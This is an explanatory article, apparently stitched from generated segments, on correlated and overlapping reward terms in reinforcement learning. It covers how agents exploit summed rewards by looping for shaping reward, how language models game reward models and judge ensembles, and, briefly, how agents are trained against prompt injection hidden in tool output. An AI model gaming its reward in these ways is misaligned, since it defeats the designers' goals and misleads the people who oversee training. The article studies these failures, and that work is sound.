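# Correlated reward terms in reward shaping: how agents exploit them and how designers respond

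## Rewards built from several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, but somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward. This rule usually adds several terms together, such as a large amount for winning, a small amount for getting closer to winning, and a penalty for wasting time.

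Designers add smaller reward terms because agents often win too rarely to learn from winning alone. This practice, called reward shaping, has made hard tasks learnable, but it has also produced agents that collect the smaller rewards and neglect the task. One of several possible reasons is that different terms may reward much the same behavior.

### A corridor, a key and a door

One game small enough to work through by hand takes place in a corridor 21 squares long. The agent starts on the leftmost square, which also holds a key, and a locked door is on the rightmost square, twenty moves away. The agent can step left, step right, pick up the key or put it down. If it reaches the last square carrying the key, the door opens and the game ends.

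A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the agent's square and the key's location. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Before training, the policy is close to random. An agent following a good policy for the corridor picks up the key and then steps right twenty times. An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish.

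Now let the door pay 10 and nothing else pay anything. Because the door is what the designer cares about, this is the *task reward*. The total that the agent collects over an episode is its *return*, and most training methods use a discounted version of it. They multiply a reward that comes t steps after the start by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number a little below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

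With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the door has a return of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. If it takes 100 extra steps to get there, the return drops to 3.0.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a game can go on forever, and it also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that rewards count over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Many games last far longer. At that γ, a win worth 10 that comes after a thousand steps is worth 0.0004 at the start, so a designer who wants it to influence the agent's first moves has to set γ closer to 1.

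### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Even with γ very close to 1, a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from because, as Roy describes it, the agent explores without any feedback until it stumbles on the solution. In the corridor, an agent that wanders about will eventually bring the key to the door. But if any wrong button ended the game, a random agent would have to press 21 correct buttons in a row, with four to choose from each time, and would succeed in about one game in four trillion. Ten more squares would make success about a million times less likely.

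Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explains that without a reward signal the agent cannot update its policy, so it keeps acting at random. When a reward finally comes after a long series of actions, it is unclear which of them led to it.

One answer is to improve exploration by giving the agent a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen. Theorists have shown that such bonuses reduce the number of steps the search needs from exponential to polynomial in the number of states. But Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that, in the worst case, even the best general-purpose strategy has to visit every state at least once. A realistic game has far too many states for that. Practitioners often prefer to put what they know about the task into the reward.

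Gupta and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how hints reduce exploration. The agent starts in the middle and the goal lies in one half. Without hints, the agent explores both halves, but a good hint lets it ignore one. They also prove that a hint can reduce how much play an agent needs if it is within a constant factor of the best return obtainable from each state. Their algorithm leaves the task reward unchanged and uses the hint to scale the exploration bonus and cap its estimates of future return. Designers more commonly add the hint to the reward, so the proof gives only limited support for everyday shaping.

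An extra reward of this kind is called a *shaping reward*. In Roy's chess example, the task reward comes with the win, and a shaping reward might come with each captured piece. In the corridor, the designer might give a shaping reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, since the door does not open without it.

### The weighted sum

With more than one payment the designer has to combine them, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

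R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Each r is a *reward term*, a quantity that the designer's code measures at every step. Each w is a *weight*, a fixed number that sets how much one unit of its term adds to R, the *summed reward*. In the corridor, r₁ is 1 on the step when the door opens, r₂ is 1 on any step when the agent picks up the key, and both are 0 otherwise. The weights are w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.2, so opening the door adds as much to R as picking up the key fifty times.

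Real rewards tend to have more than two terms. In Lunar Lander, a small game popular in research, the agent fires engines to set a craft down gently. The version in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) has eight reward terms: distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of the side engine, use of the main engine, crashing and landing safely. The researchers used an algorithm to learn the weights and scored each result by its agreement with preferences over whole flights. The learned weights varied considerably between runs. In one run, leg contact had a weight of 4.74 and a safe landing had 24.70. In another, leg contact had a weight of −0.72, making it a small penalty, and a safe landing had 60.92. Both sets of weights scored 0.84 for agreement with the preferences.

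A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. A reward that put 60 per cent of its weight on correct syntax led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for a reward without that emphasis. The researchers suspect that the lopsided reward steered training towards poor policies. If so, the low score was due as much to the training run as to the reward.

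Better weights may not be enough to fix some rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for the racing game, and the researchers retuned the weights of two that had turned out badly against one that had turned out well. Retuning helped in one case but was not enough in the other. Two cases are few, but they fit Roy's report that designers generally work by trial and error, and that each trial requires a full training run.

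The learning algorithm receives only R, with none of this detail. A policy-gradient method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so, in steps small enough to keep the new policy near the old one. The *advantage* of an action is how much higher a return it leads to than the policy gets on average from the same state, and the larger its magnitude, the stronger the update. If picking up the key has a high advantage, PPO will make it more frequent, regardless of why the designer rewarded it.

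### Small payments that repeat

The designer of the corridor priced a door at fifty pick-ups. But the door opens once, and the agent can put the key down and pick it up again. An agent that plays as intended earns 0.2 for the key and 8.2 for the door, 8.4 in all. An agent that stays on the first square and picks up the key on every second step earns

0.2 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10.05

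and never opens the door. Training maximises the discounted sum over the whole episode, so what matters is the price of an event multiplied by how often the agent can make it happen, and the exchange rate covers only the price.

The key trick becomes more attractive when the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.999, the intended route is worth 10 and the trick is worth 100. With γ = 0.9, the intended route is worth 1.4 and the trick 1.05, so the agent would open the door. But an agent that discounts future rewards that heavily is little use in a long game, where the win is hundreds or thousands of steps away.

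A time limit helps only partly, because the agent can still gain by picking up the key repeatedly before it opens the door. Suppose the game stops after 200 steps and γ is again 0.99. The best policy now picks up the key ninety times and opens the door one step before the end, for a return of about 9.8. The agent wins every game, so its win rate alone doesn't reveal the problem.

*Exploitation* is earning a high summed reward through behaviour that does not serve the task. Roy describes an agent that is rewarded whenever it makes progress towards its destination, and that runs in circles to make the same progress repeatedly. Devidze borrows an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage might create more garbage to collect. In Devidze's terms, these rewards lack *invariance*, because the policy that is best under the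 new reward is no longer best for the original task.

Each of these problems, including the trick with the key, comes from a single term that rewards something the agent can repeat at will, and would occur even without any other shaping reward. In the corridor, the designer can easily fix this by rewarding only the first pick-up or by using potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping gives the agent the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, so it subtracts reward when the agent puts the key down.

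A shaping reward nearly always rewards a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as holding a key when the goal is to win the game. Designers have limited choice, since code can reward only what it can measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model to act as an agent, describes a summed reward with five terms: one for a correct answer, one for grounding, and penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. The training software passed the reward code only the text of the model's output and the right answer, so the code had to reconstruct grounding, cost and redundancy from that text. The summed reward produced better behaviour than a reward for correctness alone, but the other terms counted whether or not the answer was correct, and the model later exploited this.

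Some summed rewards combine separate aims. In Roy's example, a navigation task, the agent must reach its target and avoid obstacles. The designer wants both, and neither is a hint about the other. Designers choose shaping rewards, however, because they correlate with the task reward. Capturing pieces correlates with winning at chess, and a lunar lander that comes down safely normally has its legs on the ground. In the corridor, no agent opens the door without having picked up the key, so even after the designer has closed the loophole, the intended route collects two rewards on the way to one success. The formula for R adds such terms as it would unrelated ones, even though they partly measure the same thing.

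## What it means for reward terms to overlap or correlate

Reward terms can overlap or correlate in several ways, and authors who call terms "correlated" do not always say which they mean. A designer may have written the same term twice. An agent may be unable to earn one term without earning another. Two terms may rise and fall together only in the episodes that the current policy produces. A term may also correlate with success at the task rather than with another term. A designer who confuses these cases can easily delete a useful term or keep a harmful one.

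### Duplicates, and terms that need each other

Two reward terms are *exact duplicates* if one is a constant multiple of the other in every episode that any policy could produce. For example, a racing reward might have one term for average speed and another for distance covered per minute.

Few designers would deliberately make one reward term duplicate another, but a later change to the reward can nearly do so. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a language model to write function calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. One term scored the accuracy of the call, and another paid 1 if a program could parse the JSON. The researchers also used a *gate*, a rule that here set every secondary term to zero unless the accuracy reward was positive. An accurate call always parses, so with the gate in place the format term paid 1 exactly when the accuracy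 reward was positive. The model therefore earned no format reward for a wrong answer, even if the JSON was well formed.

*Overlap* is the broader notion. Two terms overlap if they reward the same event, or if the agent can earn one only when it earns the other. In the corridor, the door term overlaps with the key term because the door does not open without the key. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, describe a longer chain of dependencies in training language models to write programs. A program can compile only if its syntax is valid, run only if it compiles, and pass its tests only if it runs. Their reward has a separate term for each step.

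Overlap of this kind comes from the reward code and the rules of the environment, so it holds for every policy. A designer can find it before training by asking whether one term can give reward when another does not.

### Correlation across the episodes of one policy

*Correlation between terms* is their tendency to rise and fall together in the behaviour of a given policy. To measure it, one runs the policy for a number of episodes and records what each term paid in each. If the terms paid x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation coefficient is

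ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation ρ between two reward terms x and y lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points (x, y) lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means x and y have no linear relation. Multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change ρ, so two terms with tiny weights can correlate strongly and still add almost nothing to the summed reward.

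Suppose the designer of the corridor closes the loophole by rewarding only the first key pick-up. Here are six invented episodes from a policy early in training and six from a later one, where 1 means the agent earned the reward term.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy, key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early policy, door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later policy, key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
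| Later policy, door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the early policy, the averages are 1/2 for the key and 1/3 for the door. The numerator is 1 and the two sums under the root are 1.5 and 1.33, so ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the later policy, the numerator is 0.33 and the sums are 0.83 and 1.33, so ρ is about 0.32. The reward code has not changed, and the door still requires the key. The correlation fell because the agent got better at picking up the key but not at reaching the door.

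If the agent began picking up the key in every episode, the correlation would be undefined, because the key term would no longer vary and the formula would divide by zero. The terms would still overlap as completely as before.

The correlation can even change sign. If the loophole is reopened and the game is limited to 200 steps, a policy could pick up the key once and go straight to the door in three episodes, then spend the other three picking up the key 100 times. Only the episodes with one pick-up would end at the door, so ρ = −1.

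For pairs of yes-or-no terms where one requires the other, Hu and colleagues derive a shortcut. If the agent earns the easier term in a fraction a of episodes and the harder one in a fraction b, then

ρ = √[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]

Hu and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with equal rewards for running without errors and for passing every test. After about 100 training steps, the share of programs that ran levelled off at 0.92 to 0.96, while the share that passed rose from about 0.36 to 0.54. With a = 0.94, the formula gives a correlation that rises from 0.19 to 0.27 over that stretch. They calculated correlations within groups of answers to the same problem, so their figures may differ from these, but they report the same upward trend and describe it as the two signals increasingly overlapping. In the sense used here, the overlap never changed, because every program that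 passed its tests also ran. A designer who looked for overlap by searching for high correlations would probably have missed this pair.

The correlation between two reward terms also depends on whether we measure it per step or per episode. On the direct route through the corridor, the agent earns the key reward on its first action and the door reward on its twenty-first. Because the two rewards never arrive on the same step, their correlation across those 21 steps is −0.05, even though their episode totals are perfectly correlated. Training maximises the return of an episode, so it usually makes sense to compare episode totals.

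### Correlation with the goal, and conflict

Replacing the second term with task success in the same formula measures how well the first term, such as captures in chess, serves as a proxy for success under the current policy. This correlation also depends on the policy, so training on the proxy can destroy it.

Correlation with the goal and correlation between terms are easy to confuse because both can go wrong in the same reward. *What Broke & Why* calls its five-term sum "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one", because four of the terms counted even for wrong answers. The reward would have had this weakness even if its terms had been uncorrelated with one another.

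There is also a mathematical link between the two. If two terms have correlations r₁ and r₂ with success, their correlation with each other cannot be lower than

r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

Two proxies that each correlate with success at 0.8 must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more. A designer who insisted on uncorrelated terms could not use both, however useful they were.

Terms *conflict* when the agent can improve one only by giving up some of another. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) formalizes this in the usual way. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*, and moving along the front to improve one objective always worsens another. A weighted sum picks a point on the front without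 showing how much of one objective was given up for another. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) criticizes weighted sums for this, and adds that carefully chosen weights may not suit another task.

Hu and colleagues trained agents on two reward terms that can conflict. Each agent used software tools for a user while an attacker hid instructions in the tools' output. One term gave a reward of 1 if the agent finished the user's task, and the other gave 1 if the attacker failed. An agent that refuses to use its tools gets the second reward but not the first, because it avoids the attack without finishing the task.

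In practice the terms did not always conflict. Before training, a small model completed 14.6 per cent of its tasks under attack, and attackers succeeded in 3.9 per cent of cases. The researchers trained it on the plain sum of the terms with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Task completion rose to 66.9 per cent and successful attacks fell to zero, so both terms improved. A second copy, trained with the researchers' own variant of GRPO, completed 84.4 per cent of tasks but let through six attacks out of 390. Six attacks are too few to prove a trade-off, but one would expect a trade-off at this higher level of performance. A poor policy can improve on every term at once, but as it approaches the Pareto front it has less room to improve on one term without getting worse on another.

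### Double counting in a plain sum

*Double counting* is the increase in a behaviour's total pay when overlapping terms each reward it. For exact duplicates the algebra takes one line:

w₁r + w₂r = (w₁ + w₂)r

Including a reward term twice at the same weight has the same effect as doubling its weight, which can change which policy is best. For example, a delivery robot might have one term for speed and one for safety, both with weight 1. A fast route scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety, for a total of 1.4. A slow route scores 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 1.5, so it is better. If the designer adds a duplicate of the speed term, the fast route becomes better, with a total of 2.3 compared to 2.0 for the slow route.

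Partial overlap is more selective. Hu and colleagues' program-writing reward gives 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running and 0.60 for passing all tests. These terms add up, so a program that compiles but doesn't run earns 0.10, one that runs but fails a test earns 0.35, and one that passes every test earns 0.95.

| What the program does | Pay from these four terms |
|---|---|
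| Has invalid syntax | 0 |
| Has valid syntax but does not compile | 0.05 |
| Compiles but crashes | 0.10 |
| Runs but fails a test | 0.35 |
| Passes every test | 0.95 |

The formula shows 0.60 next to passing the tests, but a program that passes collects 0.95, because it has necessarily earned the other three terms on the way. A program that runs and fails a test earns 0.35, exactly what it would earn if the test term did not exist. Double counting raises the pay of the behaviour that the terms share and leaves everything else where it was. (The full reward also has terms for format, for resemblance to a reference solution and for speed. The speed term pays only if the program passes, so it raises the pay for a correct program further.)

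Penalties can add up in the same way. In their reward for tool calls, Hu and colleagues score the function name from −0.5 to 0.5, the parameter names from −1 to 1 and the parameter values from −1.5 to 1.5. Parameter names can match only if the function matches, and values can match only if the names do. A completely correct call scores 3 on these terms, while one with only the function name wrong scores −3. That one mistake lowers the reward by 6 points, although the function name's own term, which has the smallest weight of the three, accounts for only 1 of them.

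### Do correlated terms distort the reward?

Correlation between reward terms is a distortion that designers should remove only if the terms reward the same behaviour, the total reward differs from what the designer intended, that difference changes what the agent does, and the change is for the worse.

Two reward terms can correlate without rewarding the same behaviour. As a lunar lander learns to control its engines, it descends more slowly and tilts less, so its speed and tilt terms correlate across flights. The terms still measure different things, because a craft can be slow and tilted, or fast and upright.

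It is harder to tell whether the total differs from what the designer intended. Only the sum matters to the agent, so if 0.95 is the right total reward for a working program, a designer who chose the weights with the raw terms in mind has nothing to correct, and adjusting for the correlation would make the reward wrong. This may well be true of the tool-call reward, since a call to the wrong function is useless however good its parameters are. This objection to adjusting for correlation is sound if the designer has worked out what each outcome earns in total.

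Designers usually list a weight beside each term. Somebody who reads 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the tool-call reward could easily believe that function names matter least, when an error in the name loses the most reward. With seven or eight terms and several dependencies, few people would work out the combined effects in their heads.

There is little direct evidence that designers make this mistake. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that language models are good at proposing reward terms but poor at setting their weights. Their system therefore uses a language model to propose the terms and a numerical search to set the weights, by training agents with different weights and comparing them. They report better rewards than existing automated methods across 35 robotics tasks. This supports the view that choosing terms and weighting them are different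 skills. But the designers here were language models, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether overlap was what made the weights bad. Their system discards reward functions whose terms match those of another candidate, to avoid training twice on the same idea, but it does not check for double counting within a single reward function.

Even an unintended total may leave behaviour alone. In the program-writing reward, a program that passes every test earns more than one that fails, with or without the three smaller terms. The overlap changes the size of the gaps, which can affect how quickly the agent learns, but the top of the ranking stays put. In the delivery robot's reward, the duplicate changed the ranking because it added weight to one side of a trade-off. (All this assumes a plain sum. If the training software rescales terms by how much they vary, the effective weights depend on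 the data as well.)

In *Reinforcement Learning on Multiple Correlated Signals*, Brys and Nowé (2014) call objectives correlated if a policy that is nearly optimal for one is nearly optimal for all. Their example is traffic lights, where policies that reduce the average delay for cars also increase the number of cars that get through. Because such terms have no serious trade-off between them, extra weight on one can do only limited harm to the others. This definition concerns the best policies for a problem, so it differs from a correlation across the episodes of one policy.

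Suppose some policy comes within ε₁ of the best possible return on term 1, within ε₂ on term 2, and so on. An agent that maximises the sum of the terms with positive weights earns at least as much in total as that policy, so its weighted shortfalls add up to at most w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_Kε_K. If term 1 is the task reward, the agent's shortfall on it is at most this amount divided by w₁. If every ε is zero, the agent achieves the best possible task return whatever the positive weights are.

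In the corridor, if the agent receives the key reward only once, the direct route is the best policy for both the key term and the door term. Every ε is then zero, and the designer could double the key term's weight or include the term five times without harm. If the agent receives the reward for every pick-up, the best policy for the key term never opens the door. No policy is then close to the best on both terms, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

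Brys and Nowé treat correlated signals as useful, because an agent with several estimates of nearly the same thing can rely on whichever is most trustworthy in its current state. They report that this improved learning in traffic control and in a pursuit game. High correlation alone is therefore a poor reason to remove a term. The designer needs to know what reward the agent can collect without finishing the task.

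### A second measure as a check on the first

Some designers add a related term for a different purpose. They know that their first proxy is sometimes wrong, and they hope a second proxy will catch those cases. This works less well the more often the two proxies make the same errors.

Write each measure as the true quality plus an error. Suppose that there are K measures, that every error has variance s² (the average squared size of the error, if errors average zero), and that any two errors have correlation p. The designer averages the measures. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

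[Ks² + K(K − 1)ps²] / K² = s²(p + (1 − p)/K)

With five independent measures, p is 0 and the variance of their average falls to 0.2s². With p = 0.8 it falls only to 0.84s², so the typical error shrinks by about 8 per cent. A hundred measures would bring the variance to 0.802s², and no number of them could bring it below 0.8s², because averaging doesn't reduce the error that the measures share.

The p in this formula is the correlation between *errors*, which can differ greatly from the correlation between scores. Two excellent measures have highly correlated scores because both follow the true quality. Suppose that quality varies independently of the errors. If quality has variance 9 and the errors have variance 1 and are independent of each other, the scores correlate at 0.9. If quality has variance 1 and the errors have variance 9 and correlate at 0.89, the scores also correlate at 0.9,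 but mostly because the measures share errors.

Scores alone can't show whether measures agree because they track true quality or because they share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They take any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, add it to the supposed true quality, and subtract it from every measure's error. The scores, and therefore the disagreements between them, stay the same, but the shared error changes. Disagreement can expose errors that only some measures make, but finding an error that all of them make requires outside evidence, such as a test suite or a human check.

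Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful because it favours answers whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed with variance v after averaging, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. When n = 32 and each measure's error has variance s² = 1, this bound is 2.6 for a single measure, 2.4 for five measures whose errors have correlation p = 0.8, and 1.2 for five measures with independent errors.

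In practice, errors are correlated enough to matter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the errors on those items, the judge answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of the set, so adding a tenth judge with the same bias would not have helped much.

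Afrin and Shihab estimate that one panel of four judges is worth about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low because they measured each judge's error using another model as a stand-in for the truth. They show that noise in the stand-in looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

### What ensembles of reward models showed

The largest experiments on shared errors come from language models. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers use its score as the reward when they train a language model, which may learn to produce bad answers that score well. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they will not all be wrong about the same answer.

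In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could see when the reward models' scores rose while the "true" score fell. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalised mean prevented any such decline. The plain mean also prevented it when the training labels were clean, but not when the researchers flipped a quarter of them. Under PPO training, the lowest score and the penalised mean also needed a small penalty for straying from the original language model.

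Taking the lowest score in an ensemble works only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied cases where every member overrates the same answer, using mostly human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 for each task and model size. On data similar to their training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

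This disagreement made ensembles useful. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the original system's output. It preferred the selected summary 85.3 per cent of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3 per cent when it used an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent when it used an ensemble of five separately pretrained models. Ensembles worked better when their members had less in common, as the variance formula predicts.

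Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the reward models in the ensemble shared. A model trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50 per cent when the model was trained with the ensemble, and also with each of three of its members individually. When models were trained to write high-quality summaries, the summaries doubled in length. When they were trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

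Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of answers agreed less and less over the same kind of training, which is another case of correlation changing with the policy. The average correlation can fall even while all the models still share the one error that matters. In this case, the models came to disagree more about answers in general but still agreed that a list or a longer summary was an improvement.

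Later work has used more varied ensembles. Afrin and Shihab compared panels of five judges with single judges on school mathematics problems, choosing from up to 32 answers. The panels chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often and overstated the quality of their choices less. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

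*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble under the heavier pressure of training. The reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Using models from different developers was evidently not enough to make their errors independent. But this ensemble was also easy to exploit, because it used a plain mean, which had failed under noisy labels for Coste and colleagues, and because one of the four evaluators was the model being trained.

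## How an agent exploits the summed reward

An agent can exploit a summed reward by repeating a rewarded behaviour instead of finishing the task, as the corridor agent did with its key. It can also learn to collect a proxy reward without achieving the success that used to come with it. Both exploits can occur without overlapping terms, but overlap can increase the reward they yield.

### A loop that two terms make profitable

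Suppose that finishing a game pays 10, takes 50 steps and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 6.05, at the start. The agent can also walk a four-step loop that brings it back to where it began, picking up a coin that reappears on every lap. A shaping term pays 0.2 for the coin at the end of the lap. An agent that loops for ever collects

0.2 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + …) = 0.2 × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 4.88

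This is less than 6.05, so the best policy ignores the coin and finishes.

Suppose the designer adds a term that gives 0.2 whenever the score on the screen goes up. Coins raise the score, so each lap now gives 0.4 and looping forever is worth 9.75. Finishing is still worth 6.05, assuming it doesn't change the score, so the best policy never finishes. Looping is better than finishing once a lap gives more than about 0.248. Each term alone gives only 0.2 a lap, so a designer who compared each one with finishing separately would have approved both.

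One might expect the agent to compromise by looping for a while and then finishing. To see why it gains nothing by this, let L be the value of looping for ever, F the value of finishing at once, and g = 0.99⁴ the discount over one lap. An agent that walks k laps gives up all the later ones, which are worth gᵏL at the start, so it earns L − gᵏL from looping. It then finishes k laps late, which is worth gᵏF. The total is

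(1 − gᵏ)L + gᵏF

The two weights add up to 1, so this value is a weighted average of L and F and can't exceed the larger of them. The best policy therefore switches abruptly from never looping to never finishing as the reward per lap crosses the break-even point. With both terms in place, 25 laps followed by a finish are worth 8.40, compared to 9.75 for looping forever. With one term, they are worth 5.31, compared to 6.05 for finishing at once.

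The argument assumes no time limit. If the game stops after 200 steps, the agent can't loop forever. With both terms, it earns the most, about 8.9, by walking 37 laps and finishing at step 198. Looping until time runs out earns about 8.4. This is why the corridor agent with a time limit still opened the door.

The argument also requires γ to be below 1. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a shaping reward adds 3 for each step to the right, towards the goal. A step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it was. Each such detour adds 1 to the total reward, so the agent always gains by making another before it reaches the goal.

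A single shaping term causes Klassen's loop, and one could also cause the coin loop at a higher discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the coin term alone makes looping worth 9.88, while finishing is worth 7.78. At γ = 0.99, the overlap between the two terms caused the exploit because neither was large enough alone, but their sum was.

Overlap between reward terms can also strengthen the incentive to do the intended task. If the second term had duplicated the reward for finishing, finishing would have been worth 12.1 and the loop would still have been worth 4.88. The overlapping terms for writing programs also strengthen the incentive to do the intended task.

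### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example of a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article in Danish, describes how an agent learned to balance on a simulated bicycle. At each step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

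When Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, they at first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap of such a circle takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal, which earned the agent reward, and then the same distance back, which brought no penalty.

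The progress term alone is enough to explain the circling, because it rewards the rider for moving toward the goal but doesn't penalize moving away. The penalty for falling can't explain it, because it penalizes circling no more than riding straight if the rider stays upright.

Later retellings of the story describe the reward less precisely. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes an agent that moved in small circles and earned reward for moving near the goal. That suggests a reward for *being* close, which an agent could collect only near the goal. The reward was for *getting* closer, so the agent could collect it near the start without making any net progress. The paper also mentions another loop that exploits a single reward term, in which a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated.

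*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. Potential-based shaping removes the gain from repeating a loop of actions to collect shaping reward. In a larger game such as Pokémon Red, a loop like repeated healing is harder to explain than the bicycle agent's riding in circles, because many terms contribute to the reward at once.

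### When a correlation breaks

An agent can also exploit a reward without repeating anything. Two quantities may rise and fall together in ordinary play, so the designer rewards the one that is easier to measure. During training, the agent then learns to get the rewarded quantity without the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a learned policy controls a few cars among many human drivers. The designer wants everyone's journeys to be short and uses average speed as a proxy, because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps to a motorway. Cars already on the motorway sped up, which raised the average speed, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

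Laidlaw and colleagues draw their definition of reward hacking from cases like this. They start from a *base policy*, the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, such as typical human driving. They then calculate the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across steps sampled from the base policy, with later steps discounted. If this correlation, r, is positive, the proxy is an *r-correlated proxy*. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

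Without the first of the two conditions, an agent trained to make traffic as slow as possible would count as hacking its reward, although nobody would call slowness a proxy for short journeys. Under the second, an agent that improves traffic only a little has not hacked the reward, even if a perfect reward would have led to much better results. Laidlaw and colleagues reject an earlier definition of an unhackable proxy because, as they describe it, only a multiple of the true reward could satisfy it.

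This makes "reward hacking" narrower than *exploitation* as used here, and dependent on the base policy. Take the corridor agent that picks up its key ninety times and opens the door just before time runs out. Its discounted task return is about 1.4. A random policy rarely opens the door at all, so compared to that base the agent has not hacked its reward. Compared to a policy that goes straight to the door, which earns 8.2, it has done badly enough to qualify. (In either case the key reward would also have to correlate with the task reward under the chosen base.)

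Overlap between terms is not part of the definition, but it can make a break more likely. Suppose a summed reward consists of a task term T and a shaping term S, each with variance 1 and weight 1, and that they correlate at 0.5 under the base policy. The correlation of the sum with T is

(1 + 0.5) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87

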